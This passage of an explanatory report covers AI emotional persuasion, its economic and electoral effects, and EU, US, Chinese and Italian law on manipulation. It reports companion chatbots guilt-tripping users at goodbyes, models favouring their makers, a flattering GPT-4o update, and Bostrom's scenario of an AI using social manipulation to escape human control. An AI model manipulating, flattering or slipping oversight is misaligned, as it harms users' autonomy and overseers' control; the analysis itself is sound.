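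The platform in this model doesn't need emotional skill, only the knowledge that people like this user take a long time to find the fault. The user is also equally easy to mislead at every moment, so the model doesn't cover moods or moments of weakness. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2023 model by Liu and others that comes closer to covering these, in which data help firms exploit temptation and poor self-control. In *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, Ali Makhdoumi says that platforms can predict the factors that drive impulse buying and "may use them for gain".

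### The "feeling economy"

Emotional skill could also become more valuable because AI takes over other work. Marketing and services researchers Ming-Hui Huang and Roland Rust predict a "feeling economy" in which machines handle analysis and people earn a living through empathy and relationships. With the finance professor Vojislav Maksimovic, they used US Department of Labor data on millions of workers to classify the tasks in American jobs as physical, thinking or feeling. According to the University of Maryland's *Analysis of U.S. Labor Data Suggests 'Reskilling' Workers for a 'Feeling Economy'* (2019), they found that jobs shifted towards feeling tasks between 2006 and 2016, and that pay for feeling tasks grew faster than pay for thinking tasks. Financial analysts, for instance, left more calculations to software and spent more time reassuring clients when markets fell.

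The study provides evidence of a shift, but not that AI caused it, and its data end years before current chatbots appeared. Growing demand for health care could have caused a similar shift. In *Tech layoffs signal feeling economy shift*, from the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, Rust says he and Huang had predicted job cuts at technology companies. The cuts are weak confirmation because companies cut jobs for many reasons.

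If only people can do feeling work, this forecast suggests that power would not become concentrated, because the income would go to millions of nurses, advisers and salespeople. Power would become concentrated only if AI could do that work too and a few companies owned the AI. The Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership's *Artificial Intelligence and the Feeling Economy* criticises Huang and Rust's work for arguably underplaying AI's ability to simulate emotional intelligence. Rust himself expects AI to take over most emotional tasks eventually. LLMs already outscore people on tests of emotional understanding, and participants in the fundraising experiment found the AI more empathetic than professional canvassers.

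Even then, the owners would keep the income only if customers had few alternatives. Salvi and colleagues found no reliable differences in how well the five models persuaded people to choose sponsored books. If several companies sell roughly the same skill, competition should push its price down, and most of the benefit would go to the businesses and people who use it.

Rust and Huang's 2021 book also predicts that politics will place much more emphasis on empathy and less on rational thinking, according to the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2021).

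### Forecasts of superhuman persuasion

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether an AI could take control of the world. He lists six abilities he thinks would help: hacking, strategy, technology research, making money, improving its own intelligence, and "social manipulation", which an AI could use to win supporters or talk its way out of human control. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom counts such an ability as a superpower only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined.

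Current evidence falls far short of showing that superior emotional skill could concentrate economic or political power. AI is more persuasive than individual debaters in typed conversation, but people are also influenced by political parties, broadcasters, friends and rival AIs. The computer scientist Ernest Davis also questions whether a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size made humans dominant. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect.

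Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a narrower forecast in an October 2023 post, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. He expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". AI is already more persuasive than humans in typed arguments about policy. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates of how persuasive individual humans were, and none was higher than the AI's average. The best person moved opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. But the AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can provide quickly, not from a better understanding of people's feelings.

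The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, a 2020 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, applies the data feedback loop to politics and religion. Larger movements have more money and data to build persuasion tools, and the tools improve with use. Kokotajlo expects this to leave fewer, more powerful ideologies. He adds that the balance between movements might not change if they all had equally good tools.

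Kokotajlo labels the essay speculation and provides no data on the loop. He expects persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, but thinks small advantages could matter, such as a message that spreads 10% better. If each person who sees a message passes it on to an average of 1.1 people instead of one, the audience in the twentieth round of sharing is 6.7 times as large. This holds only if people's attention doesn't run out and rival messages don't improve too.

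Barnes notes that political persuasion has usually achieved little. The propaganda and misinformation she found with measurable effects shifted vote shares by about one or two percentage points, usually with only minutes of exposure a week. Evolution should also have made people hard for strangers to manipulate. But friends and spouses probably have much more influence, because they spend so much time with us. An AI company might be able to provide every voter with a charming, opinionated partner, which a political campaign can't do.

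Barnes estimated the chances that about $100 million of extra effort could produce three kinds of AI, at least a year before AI could plan over long periods:

- 30% for a companion that many users bond with over several months, and that influences their opinions about as much as a charismatic partner would;
- 30% for the trusted assistant described earlier;
- 15% for an AI that people trust more than other sources for days, even after a warning that it may be lying.

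She called these "very made-up numbers". Many users do form strong bonds with companions, as the first half of the companion forecast predicted, but there is much less evidence for the second half. The covert eight-week campaign on basic income barely changed people's views, partly because the subject rarely came up. A companion that someone loves, and that talks openly about politics every day, might change their views more.

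### From attitude points to votes

Whether a persuasive chatbot could change an election depends on how many voters talk to it as well as on how persuasive it is:

average shift = share of voters reached × average effect per conversation

The table uses the effects that Hackenburg and colleagues found among people who answered the follow-up to the expert contest: 12.9 points right after talking to the AI and 1.9 points months later, and 7.3 points right after talking to a human. Conversations on opposite sides are assumed to cancel out.

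| Situation | Calculation | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches 10% of voters just before the election | 10% × 12.9 | 1.29 |
| AI reaches 10% of voters several months earlier | 10% × 1.9 | 0.19 |
| A rival's equally good AI also reaches 10% just before the election | 1.29 − 1.29 | 0 |
| A rival's human persuaders reach 10% just before the election | 1.29 − 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Every voter sees one invitation to chat and 0.88% accept | 0.88% × 12.9 | 0.11 |

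The last row uses the response to Chen and colleagues' test ad, which offered people a dollar. It suggests a campaign would struggle to reach 10% of voters, however persuasive its chatbot was.

A 13-point shift on an attitude scale moves someone from opposing a policy to supporting it only if they started just below the midpoint, for example at 45. In the experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. But people can change their minds about one policy and still vote as before, and the chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by only about 4 points.

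Small effects could still decide a close election. Suppose 10% of voters talk to a chatbot and one in 50 of them switches from the leading candidate to the runner-up. That is only 0.2% of voters, but each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 0.4 percentage points. That would reverse a lead of 0.3 points but not one of 3 points.

Repeated conversations might make the effect last. If the 1.9 points that remain after each conversation added up, seven conversations would leave a lasting shift of about 13 points, as much as one conversation produces at first. But later conversations may add less, because people have already heard the best arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research. Barnes notes that an AI doesn't have to persuade people permanently if it can get them to come back before the effect wears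 off.

### If shaping opinion gets cheaper

Politicians with cheap and effective persuasion might not want everyone to agree with them. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an "elite" that can choose a policy only if at least half the public supports it. The elite can pay to change public opinion, and large changes cost disproportionately more than small ones. The elite doesn't know which policy it will want next year.

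Suppose the elite values getting its way at 1 and pays 25*x*² to move a share *x* of the public. If 80% of people support a policy and the elite later wants the opposite one, it has to move 30% of the public, which costs 25 × 0.3² = 2.25, more than the change is worth. If 52% support the policy, reversing it costs only 0.01. The elite therefore benefits from keeping the public almost evenly divided, and cheaper persuasion lets it reach that point faster. Kunievsky calls this polarisation, meaning an even split on one question rather than hostility between the two sides.

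The result can change if two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. An even split is then risky for the ruling elite, because the rival can easily reverse it. The ruling elite may therefore prefer to push support to 70%. Reversing that would require the rival to move support by 20 percentage points, at a cost of 25 × 0.2² = 1, which equals all it would gain. Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-lock".

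If persuasion becomes cheap enough, this defence stops working. If moving a share *x* of the public costs 4*x*², a rival could afford to move half the public, so only unanimous support would deter it. In Kunievsky's simulations, two elites again divide the public evenly when persuasion is very cheap.

The model describes what elites would want if persuasion worked, but doesn't test whether it does. It assumes opinions stay where the last elite left them, but in the expert contest most of the AI's effect faded within months, so an elite would have to keep paying to maintain a 70% majority. Both elites also face the same costs, so the model doesn't cover the case where only one has the best AI. The mathematics doesn't include emotion, and would be the same whether elites persuaded people through schools, television or chatbots.

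### Who would gain the power?

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could strengthen people who are already powerful. Those who can afford the best systems, such as large companies, rich campaigns and governments, might use better arguments to defeat opponents. Or the companies that build the systems might gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for, which could happen even if everyone had equal access.

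Wealth brings power in the first way only if the best systems are much more persuasive than those other people can afford. So far, persuasive AI is cheap, and even a model that runs on a laptop can be as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A small charity that could never have hired a team of canvassers can now afford something more persuasive. It still has to find people who will listen, and a rich organisation can buy more advertising and contact more people. Cheap AI may therefore reduce the advantage of having skilled staff but not that of having a large audience.

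That could change if someone kept a much better system to themselves. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it for political strategy and propaganda while seizing power. This is a forecast, and propaganda is only one part of it, since the group might also use AI to take control of military systems.

Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that AI persuasion could become less effective if people learned to dismiss arguments they recognised as AI-generated. They consider the evidence for this weak, since labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't made them less persuasive. Websites that verify their users may be a stronger obstacle, because they can stop an AI from contacting people. People may also trust a chatbot less than someone they know, and the human persuaders in these experiments were all strangers.

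Suppliers can reach people more easily, because hundreds of millions already talk to their chatbots every week. They can also change what a chatbot tells all its users at once. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) cites the example of Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, which Elon Musk owns. xAI's head of engineering said that Grok's system prompt had contained an instruction to block sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

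Finke and Casper tested whether models favour the companies that made them. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, asked for comments in 25 ways, and scored how favourable the answers were. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI commented more favourably on their own company's controversies than on other companies'. The study found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta and Google.

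The researchers scored favouritism on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means that a model is always entirely favourable to its own company and entirely unfavourable to the others. xAI's models scored 0.15. In one of the more extreme answers, Claude Opus 4.7 read about a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, and advised the user to keep the subscription.

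The study can't show whether the companies intended this. It also measured what the models wrote, not what readers believed afterwards. Evidence that a model protects its maker's reputation doesn't show that it could decide an election. But the results support one premise of the argument about suppliers, that a model can favour its maker in ways users would be unlikely to notice in ordinary conversation.

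A widely used model could also influence the public without anyone planning it. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, recorded in 2025, Altman worries that if the whole world talks to one model, it might "subtly" convince people of something it had learned by accident. The interviewer, economist Tyler Cowen, replies that as a professor he finds people hard to persuade. Neither offers evidence, but even a small effect could matter at that scale. If everyone used the same model, a one-point shift in each person would move the public almost as much as a 12.9-point shift in 8% of voters.

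Competition weakens this kind of power if people use several chatbots whose biases differ, or leave one they find biased. But they first have to notice the bias, and Finke and Casper needed thousands of answers to measure it. Someone attached to one companion also has less reason to consult another. Emotional skill could probably add most to a supplier's political power through this attachment, but the direct evidence is slight. The warm chatbots that Kirk and colleagues tested raised people's self-reported reliance only modestly.

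## What do laws on emotional manipulation forbid?

Neither the European Union nor the United States forbids companies from appealing to people's emotions. Their laws mostly apply when an appeal also deceives someone or does serious harm. A companion app that uses guilt to keep someone talking for another 42 seconds will usually be legal, and so will a political chatbot that makes voters angry with true statements. China's rules on human-like AI come closer to banning emotional manipulation itself. Most of these laws are new, and there is very little evidence that any of them has changed how AI systems behave.

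### The EU's AI Act

The table lists the main European rules as of early December 2026.

| Law | What it does | In effect since | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Bans harmful manipulation, and inferring emotions at work or in education | February 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Makes organisations tell people when they use emotion recognition on them | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
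| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Bans misleading and aggressive selling | 2007 | Set nationally; at least 4% of turnover in the countries affected, for large cross-border cases |
| Digital Services Act | Bans manipulative design on online platforms | February 2024 | 6% |
| Political advertising regulation | Requires labels and restricts targeting | October 2025 | 6% |
| Digital Fairness Act | Would ban manipulative design by any trader | Proposal only | 6% |

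The AI Act's ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), is narrower than it sounds. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, it applies only if four conditions all hold:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably reducing her ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she otherwise would not have.
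4. This causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition covers subliminal techniques, such as images that flash past too quickly for a viewer to notice, and manipulative ones. The Act does not define manipulative techniques, but the Commission describes them as ones that undermine a person's autonomy, typically by exploiting biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances. The ban includes pressure that someone notices but cannot resist, so a guilt trip could count even if the user recognizes it.

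The manipulation doesn't have to be intentional either. The guidelines mention systems that pick up manipulative techniques from their training data or because the techniques earn higher rewards. A chatbot that learned guilt-inducing goodbyes from engagement data could therefore meet the second condition even if its makers never asked for them. A provider has a defence if the behaviour was incidental and the provider had taken suitable steps to prevent harm.

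For the third condition, the Commission borrows from consumer law. The influence must be more than minor, but a regulator only needs to show that it was likely to distort behaviour, not that it did. The regulator normally considers the likely effect on an average member of the group the system targets. If the system tailored its manipulation to one person, the regulator can consider the effect on that person instead.

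The guidelines exempt what they call lawful persuasion. They describe it as presenting arguments in a way that "appeals to reason and emotions" while explaining the system's objectives and how it works (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025). A large effect in an experiment doesn't establish a breach, because good arguments also change people's decisions. The exemption would be harder to apply to a chatbot with a hidden incentive, because users aren't told its objective.

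The fourth condition, significant harm, rules out most everyday cases. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how severe, widespread and lasting it is and how vulnerable the people affected are. The Commission's examples include a companion app that uses emotional cues to make users dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and could contribute to suicide, and a well-being chatbot that urges people to exercise without rest or water, leading to a heart attack. The Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up slowly and is hard to measure. It also says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

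These guidelines are not binding, as a Commission official told Foo Yun Chee of Reuters when they came out in February 2025. Courts could read the Act more broadly or narrowly than the guidelines do.

### Vulnerable people and emotion recognition

A second ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first ban, it requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. Mondaq's *Boundaries of AI* gives as examples personalised scams aimed at older people and predatory loan advertisements aimed at low-income areas. The Act's own examples of social and economic vulnerability are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority. Loneliness, grief and heartbreak are not among them, so an app that exploits a lonely 30-year-old probably has to be judged under the general ban on manipulation.

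Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, with narrow exceptions for medical and safety reasons, as eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains. The ban doesn't require proof of harm. A call centre may not use voice software to check whether its staff sound cheerful. It may use the software on customers, but must tell them under Article 50. Emotion recognition that the Act allows also counts as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight.

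The EU AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of moving. A chatbot that infers from typed messages that someone is lonely uses no biometric data, so Article 50 doesn't require its operator to tell her about the inference. Lawyers generally read the Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace as limited to biometric data too. The rules therefore cover inferences from faces and voices, but not purchase predictions based on clicks or inferences from text, which is often better evidence of what someone feels.

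The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the amendments added two bans to Article 5, one on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent and one on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. These bans took effect on 2 December and did not change the rules on manipulation. The amendments also postponed the duties for most high-risk systems, including emotion recognition, from August 2026 to December 2027.

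### European rules on selling, platforms and politics

Consumer law is in some ways broader than the AI Act because it doesn't require significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision she would not otherwise make. It also has a blacklist of practices that are always unfair, two of which involve appeals to emotion. A trader may not make a materially inaccurate claim about the danger to a customer's personal security, or her family's, if she doesn't buy, or tell her that the trader's own job or livelihood will be in jeopardy unless she does. Lawmakers wrote the directive in 2005 with human salespeople in mind, but it also applies to a company's chatbot.

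The Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, but only on online platforms, which publish content from their users, so it usually doesn't cover private conversations with an AI companion. The ban also excludes practices that consumer law or data protection law already covers, a gap that EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes as deliberate. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce risks to users' mental well-being, and offer a feed that isn't based on profiling.

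The political advertising regulation requires political ads to carry a label that identifies their sponsor. Advertisers may target people online only with data that those people provided and explicitly agreed to let them use for political ads, and they may not profile people using sensitive data such as political opinions or religion. These rules would have ruled out the service Cambridge Analytica advertised, but they don't restrict what an ad says or how angry it makes people.

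### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a Digital Fairness Act. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions on it. If they pass it, companies would have 12 months to comply.

The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would fill several of the gaps. It would ban manipulative interfaces for every trader that deals with consumers online, including companion apps. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that it would also treat the decision to keep using a service as a commercial decision. A regulator would then not have to show that an app's guilt-inducing goodbye led to a purchase.

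It would also add ten manipulative designs to the blacklist. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), these include fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. An AI companion that keeps asking a user to stay after she says goodbye might fall under the last of these.

The proposal is milder on features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and certain AI interactions. Companies would mostly have to let people switch these features off. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese summary of press reports on a leaked draft, describes the AI interactions as ones that simulate human relationships to keep people engaged.

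Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that an off switch leaves the work to users, as cookie banners do. The Commission had considered making companies turn such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

The proposal also widens the definition of a vulnerable consumer. The current definition refers to infirmity, age and credulity, and the new one would add any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a person's judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome this because it recognises that anyone can be vulnerable at times. Domínguez de Olazábal is more critical, and notes that loneliness, exhaustion or distress can change how a person responds to commercial pressure. A recently bereaved user would have a good claim to be vulnerable under the new wording, but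 someone who has had a horrible week probably would not.

The Commission's preferred plan included a general ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in the article on advertising. That article restricts ads based on profiling only when they use sensitive data or target people the trader knows to be minors.

### The United States

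The United States has no national law on emotional manipulation by AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer regulator, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Deception covers false claims and misleading omissions. To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC has to prove three things:

- The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
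- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so the guilt a user feels when ending a chat is a weak basis for a case. Financial loss is a much stronger one. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel.

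In the same month, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to describe how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The order began a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. It could produce useful evidence, because the companies' own tests are the best record of which messages keep people talking.

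State laws deal with AI companions more directly. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companion apps to remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues. The apps must also have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

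California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires a similar crisis procedure and a notice that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think it is human. Users known to be minors must get a reminder every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Other states have since addressed companion chatbots, including Connecticut with SB 5 in 2026.

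An earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to prevent their companion chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. The law still requires companies to tell adults that a companion is software, but it allows the chatbot to urge them to keep chatting when they try to leave.

State attorneys general also use general consumer law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to its protections for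 younger users and says it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. No court has decided these claims. The states mainly argue that OpenAI misled people about a product, which fits existing law more easily than a claim that the product manipulated their feelings.

### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how far American laws can restrict persuasion. Governments may ban misleading advertising, but restrictions on truthful advertising must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. Political speech has stronger protection, which often extends to false statements. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election content for this reason.

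Laws that require a company to state plain facts about its product usually face an easier test. This may be one reason state companion laws rely heavily on reminders, even though experiments have found little sign that labels reduce AI's influence.

It is unclear whether a chatbot's words count as protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida considered a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.AI companion. The judge declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the question.

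In 2024 the Supreme Court said that a social media platform expresses itself when it selects posts according to its own standards, but it left open whether the same is true of an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour. A federal appeals court has since let California enforce most of a law that restricts behaviour-based feeds for children. A law against rewarding chatbots during training for longer conversations might survive on similar grounds, because it would regulate how a company trains its product without restricting what the product can discuss.

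### China and Italy

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft banned the use of "emotional traps" to lead people into unreasonable decisions. It also barred companies from designing services to replace social contact, control users psychologically or make them addicted. The final rules took effect in July 2026 and kept the same general approach.

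The draft required AI companions to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Companions also had to offer an easy way to leave, could not obstruct users who wanted to go, and had to stop promptly when asked. Companies needed separate consent before training models on users' conversations.

The draft would also have made companies assess users' emotions and how dependent they had become, and intervene in extreme cases. That could help someone in a crisis, but it requires the kind of emotional monitoring a manipulative company would want. China's rules also come with political censorship, so other countries could not copy them unchanged.

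Italy instead used data protection law against Replika, an AI companion. Its regulator blocked Replika from processing Italian users' data in February 2023, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Replika's developer, Luka, €5 million after finding that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for using people's data, had an inadequate privacy notice and had no effective age checks. These violations are much easier to prove than emotional manipulation, but a company could correct all three without changing how its companion behaves.

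### A chatbot that uses fear to sell

If a security company's chatbot falsely tells a widow who lives alone that burglars are targeting houses like hers, the company has probably broken consumer law in both Europe and the United States. The EU's blacklist of unfair commercial practices describes almost exactly this case.

If the claim is true, the case is much weaker. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act’s prohibited practices* (2025) notes that, under the AI Act, advertising that complies with other laws is not in itself harmful manipulation. Her age might bring her under the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, but an unnecessary €400 alarm is unlikely to count as significant harm, though a loan she could not repay might.

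European consumer law can also treat accurate information as misleading if its presentation distorts the customer's decision. A regulator could argue that the chatbot misled the customer by describing every burglary in the district without saying how rare burglaries were. The regulator would need the conversation as evidence, and the chatbot may write something different to every customer. A frightening description that included all the relevant facts would probably be legal, even if it left the customer more afraid than the facts justified.

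### A companion that uses guilt at a goodbye

An AI companion that answers a goodbye with "I exist solely for you" is using a technique that could count as manipulative under the AI Act. But in De Freitas's experiment, one such message added less than a minute to conversations, which is not significant harm. A regulator would have to show that many such messages together had made a user dependent and seriously harmed her. The randomised trials of chatbots have not found harm of that kind, but they lasted only weeks.

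Consumer law bans traders from making customers feel guilty about the trader's livelihood, but this doesn't cover the AI companion, which has no livelihood and claims to be sad. The Digital Services Act usually doesn't apply to a private chat. The American state laws would require the app to remind the user that the companion isn't human, which she already knows.

The Digital Fairness Act would make a case easier because staying in the conversation would count as a commercial decision. China's draft dealt with this most directly by requiring the service to stop when the user asks. Even that rule might allow a companion to say one sad thing first, and it might miss the fear-of-missing-out reply, which worked best in the experiment.

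### A political chatbot that plays on anger

Suppose a party's chatbot finds out what makes each voter angry and talks about that until she agrees to vote. Consumer law doesn't cover her decision, because she isn't buying anything, and the FTC regulates business practices, not campaigns. The AI Act's ban requires significant harm, and changing someone's vote doesn't harm her physically, psychologically or financially. The Commission says such harms may come with broader harm to society, but it doesn't list a distorted election as a separate kind of harm.

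Other European rules would still apply. The party must tell voters that they are talking to an AI. The political advertising regulation may require the party to identify itself and limits the data it can use for targeting. The AI Act also classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, but the duties for such systems don't begin until December 2027. None of these rules stops the chatbot from making voters angry, and it can learn what angers each voter by asking them.

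In the United States, the chatbot's messages would be protected as political speech. This protection is largely intentional, because a government that could punish parties for making voters angry could also use that power against its critics. It also makes it hard to act against a company whose general-purpose chatbot quietly favours one side.

### Have the laws changed anything?

No authority appears to have announced a fine for manipulation under Article 5 of the AI Act. The European Commission's first review of the bans, *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), attributes the scarce evidence partly to delayed enforcement. The enforcement rules began to apply only in August 2026, 18 months after the bans themselves, and in May of that year countries were still choosing the authorities that would enforce them. Most of the governments consulted saw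 no need to change the list of bans, but they also said they had little practical experience to judge it by.

The review singled out self-help and emotional support chatbots. The Commission will monitor them because it needs more evidence, according to digitalGOV, a Portuguese government site. Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, objects that these chatbots remain entirely outside the high-risk rules although people have died after using them.

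Authorities have enforced older, broader laws more actively. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because its paid blue check marks misled users about which accounts were verified. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications broke the same law by encouraging compulsive use. The X decision concerned deception, and the TikTok case concerns design features that work the same way regardless of what a video makes people feel.

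There is even less evidence on compliance. A company can easily show that it displays a reminder every three hours, but not that the reminder helps. Researchers could test whether the new state laws affect manipulation by repeating De Freitas's audit of goodbyes and comparing the results with the earlier rates. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Even if the rates fell, it would be hard to attribute the change to the laws, because companies also change their models for other reasons.

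### Proposals for stronger laws

A more ambitious idea is to give technology companies a duty of loyalty, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that companies holding sensitive data should act as "information fiduciaries", and Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later argued for a broader duty not to use people's data and trust against their interests. Under such a duty, a companion app could still be warm and charge for a subscription, but it could not keep a goodbye message that worked only because users found it hard to leave.

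A duty of loyalty has an advantage over a list of forbidden tactics because it would also cover a chatbot's covert goal. Akbulut and colleagues found that chatbots with a covert goal usually steered people about as well without such tactics.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019, before Khan became head of the FTC, that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who may profit from what harms users. A duty of loyalty to users would achieve little if it gave way to those duties, and if it took priority, many advertising-funded companies would have to change their whole business. Courts would also have to decide what is in a user's interest, which might be hard if, for example, a lonely man had enjoyed spending two hours with an AI companion.

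To address this vagueness, Cass Sunstein argues for a right not to be manipulated, which the law would at first enforce only in the worst cases, such as tricking people into paying for something they didn't agree to. That would give companies clearer rules, but most emotional influence would remain legal.

A law could also restrict what developers train their models on. It could forbid them to reward a chatbot for longer conversations, or to train it on emotional confidences without consent. This would address the cause of some manipulation, and inspectors could check a company's reward model more easily than millions of private chats. But engagement data can also reveal which stories people enjoy. Such a ban would not have covered the GPT-4o update that made the model flattering, which OpenAI attributed partly to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Limits on personal data might reduce political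 persuasion only slightly, because personalisation added little persuasive effect in Hackenburg's experiments.

Critics of the Digital Fairness Act object to its central concept, "addictive design." The ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, calls it a made-up category and says the Commission cited no clinical evidence that such design features cause addiction. It argues that books and television could also count as addictive if the test is "compulsive" or "excessive" use, and that authorities would enforce such a vague rule inconsistently. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal to protect children, are the first to use the term in the operative provisions of EU legislation, so no case law clarifies it.

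The ITIF is right that the evidence for addiction is weak, but consumer law doesn't normally require a medical diagnosis to protect people from a sales tactic. A rule requiring services to let users leave when they say goodbye would avoid the argument about addiction and be easy to test.

The Commission estimates that its proposal would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, about €30 for each EU resident. Part of that figure is the value of lost time, which depends on how much of the time people regret. But stronger rules would also cost money and remove some things people value. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them, saying it might unintentionally keep minors from using such tools at all. A strict ban on emotional language could make a chatbot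 colder towards someone who needs comfort, or less likely to frighten a man with chest pain into calling an ambulance.
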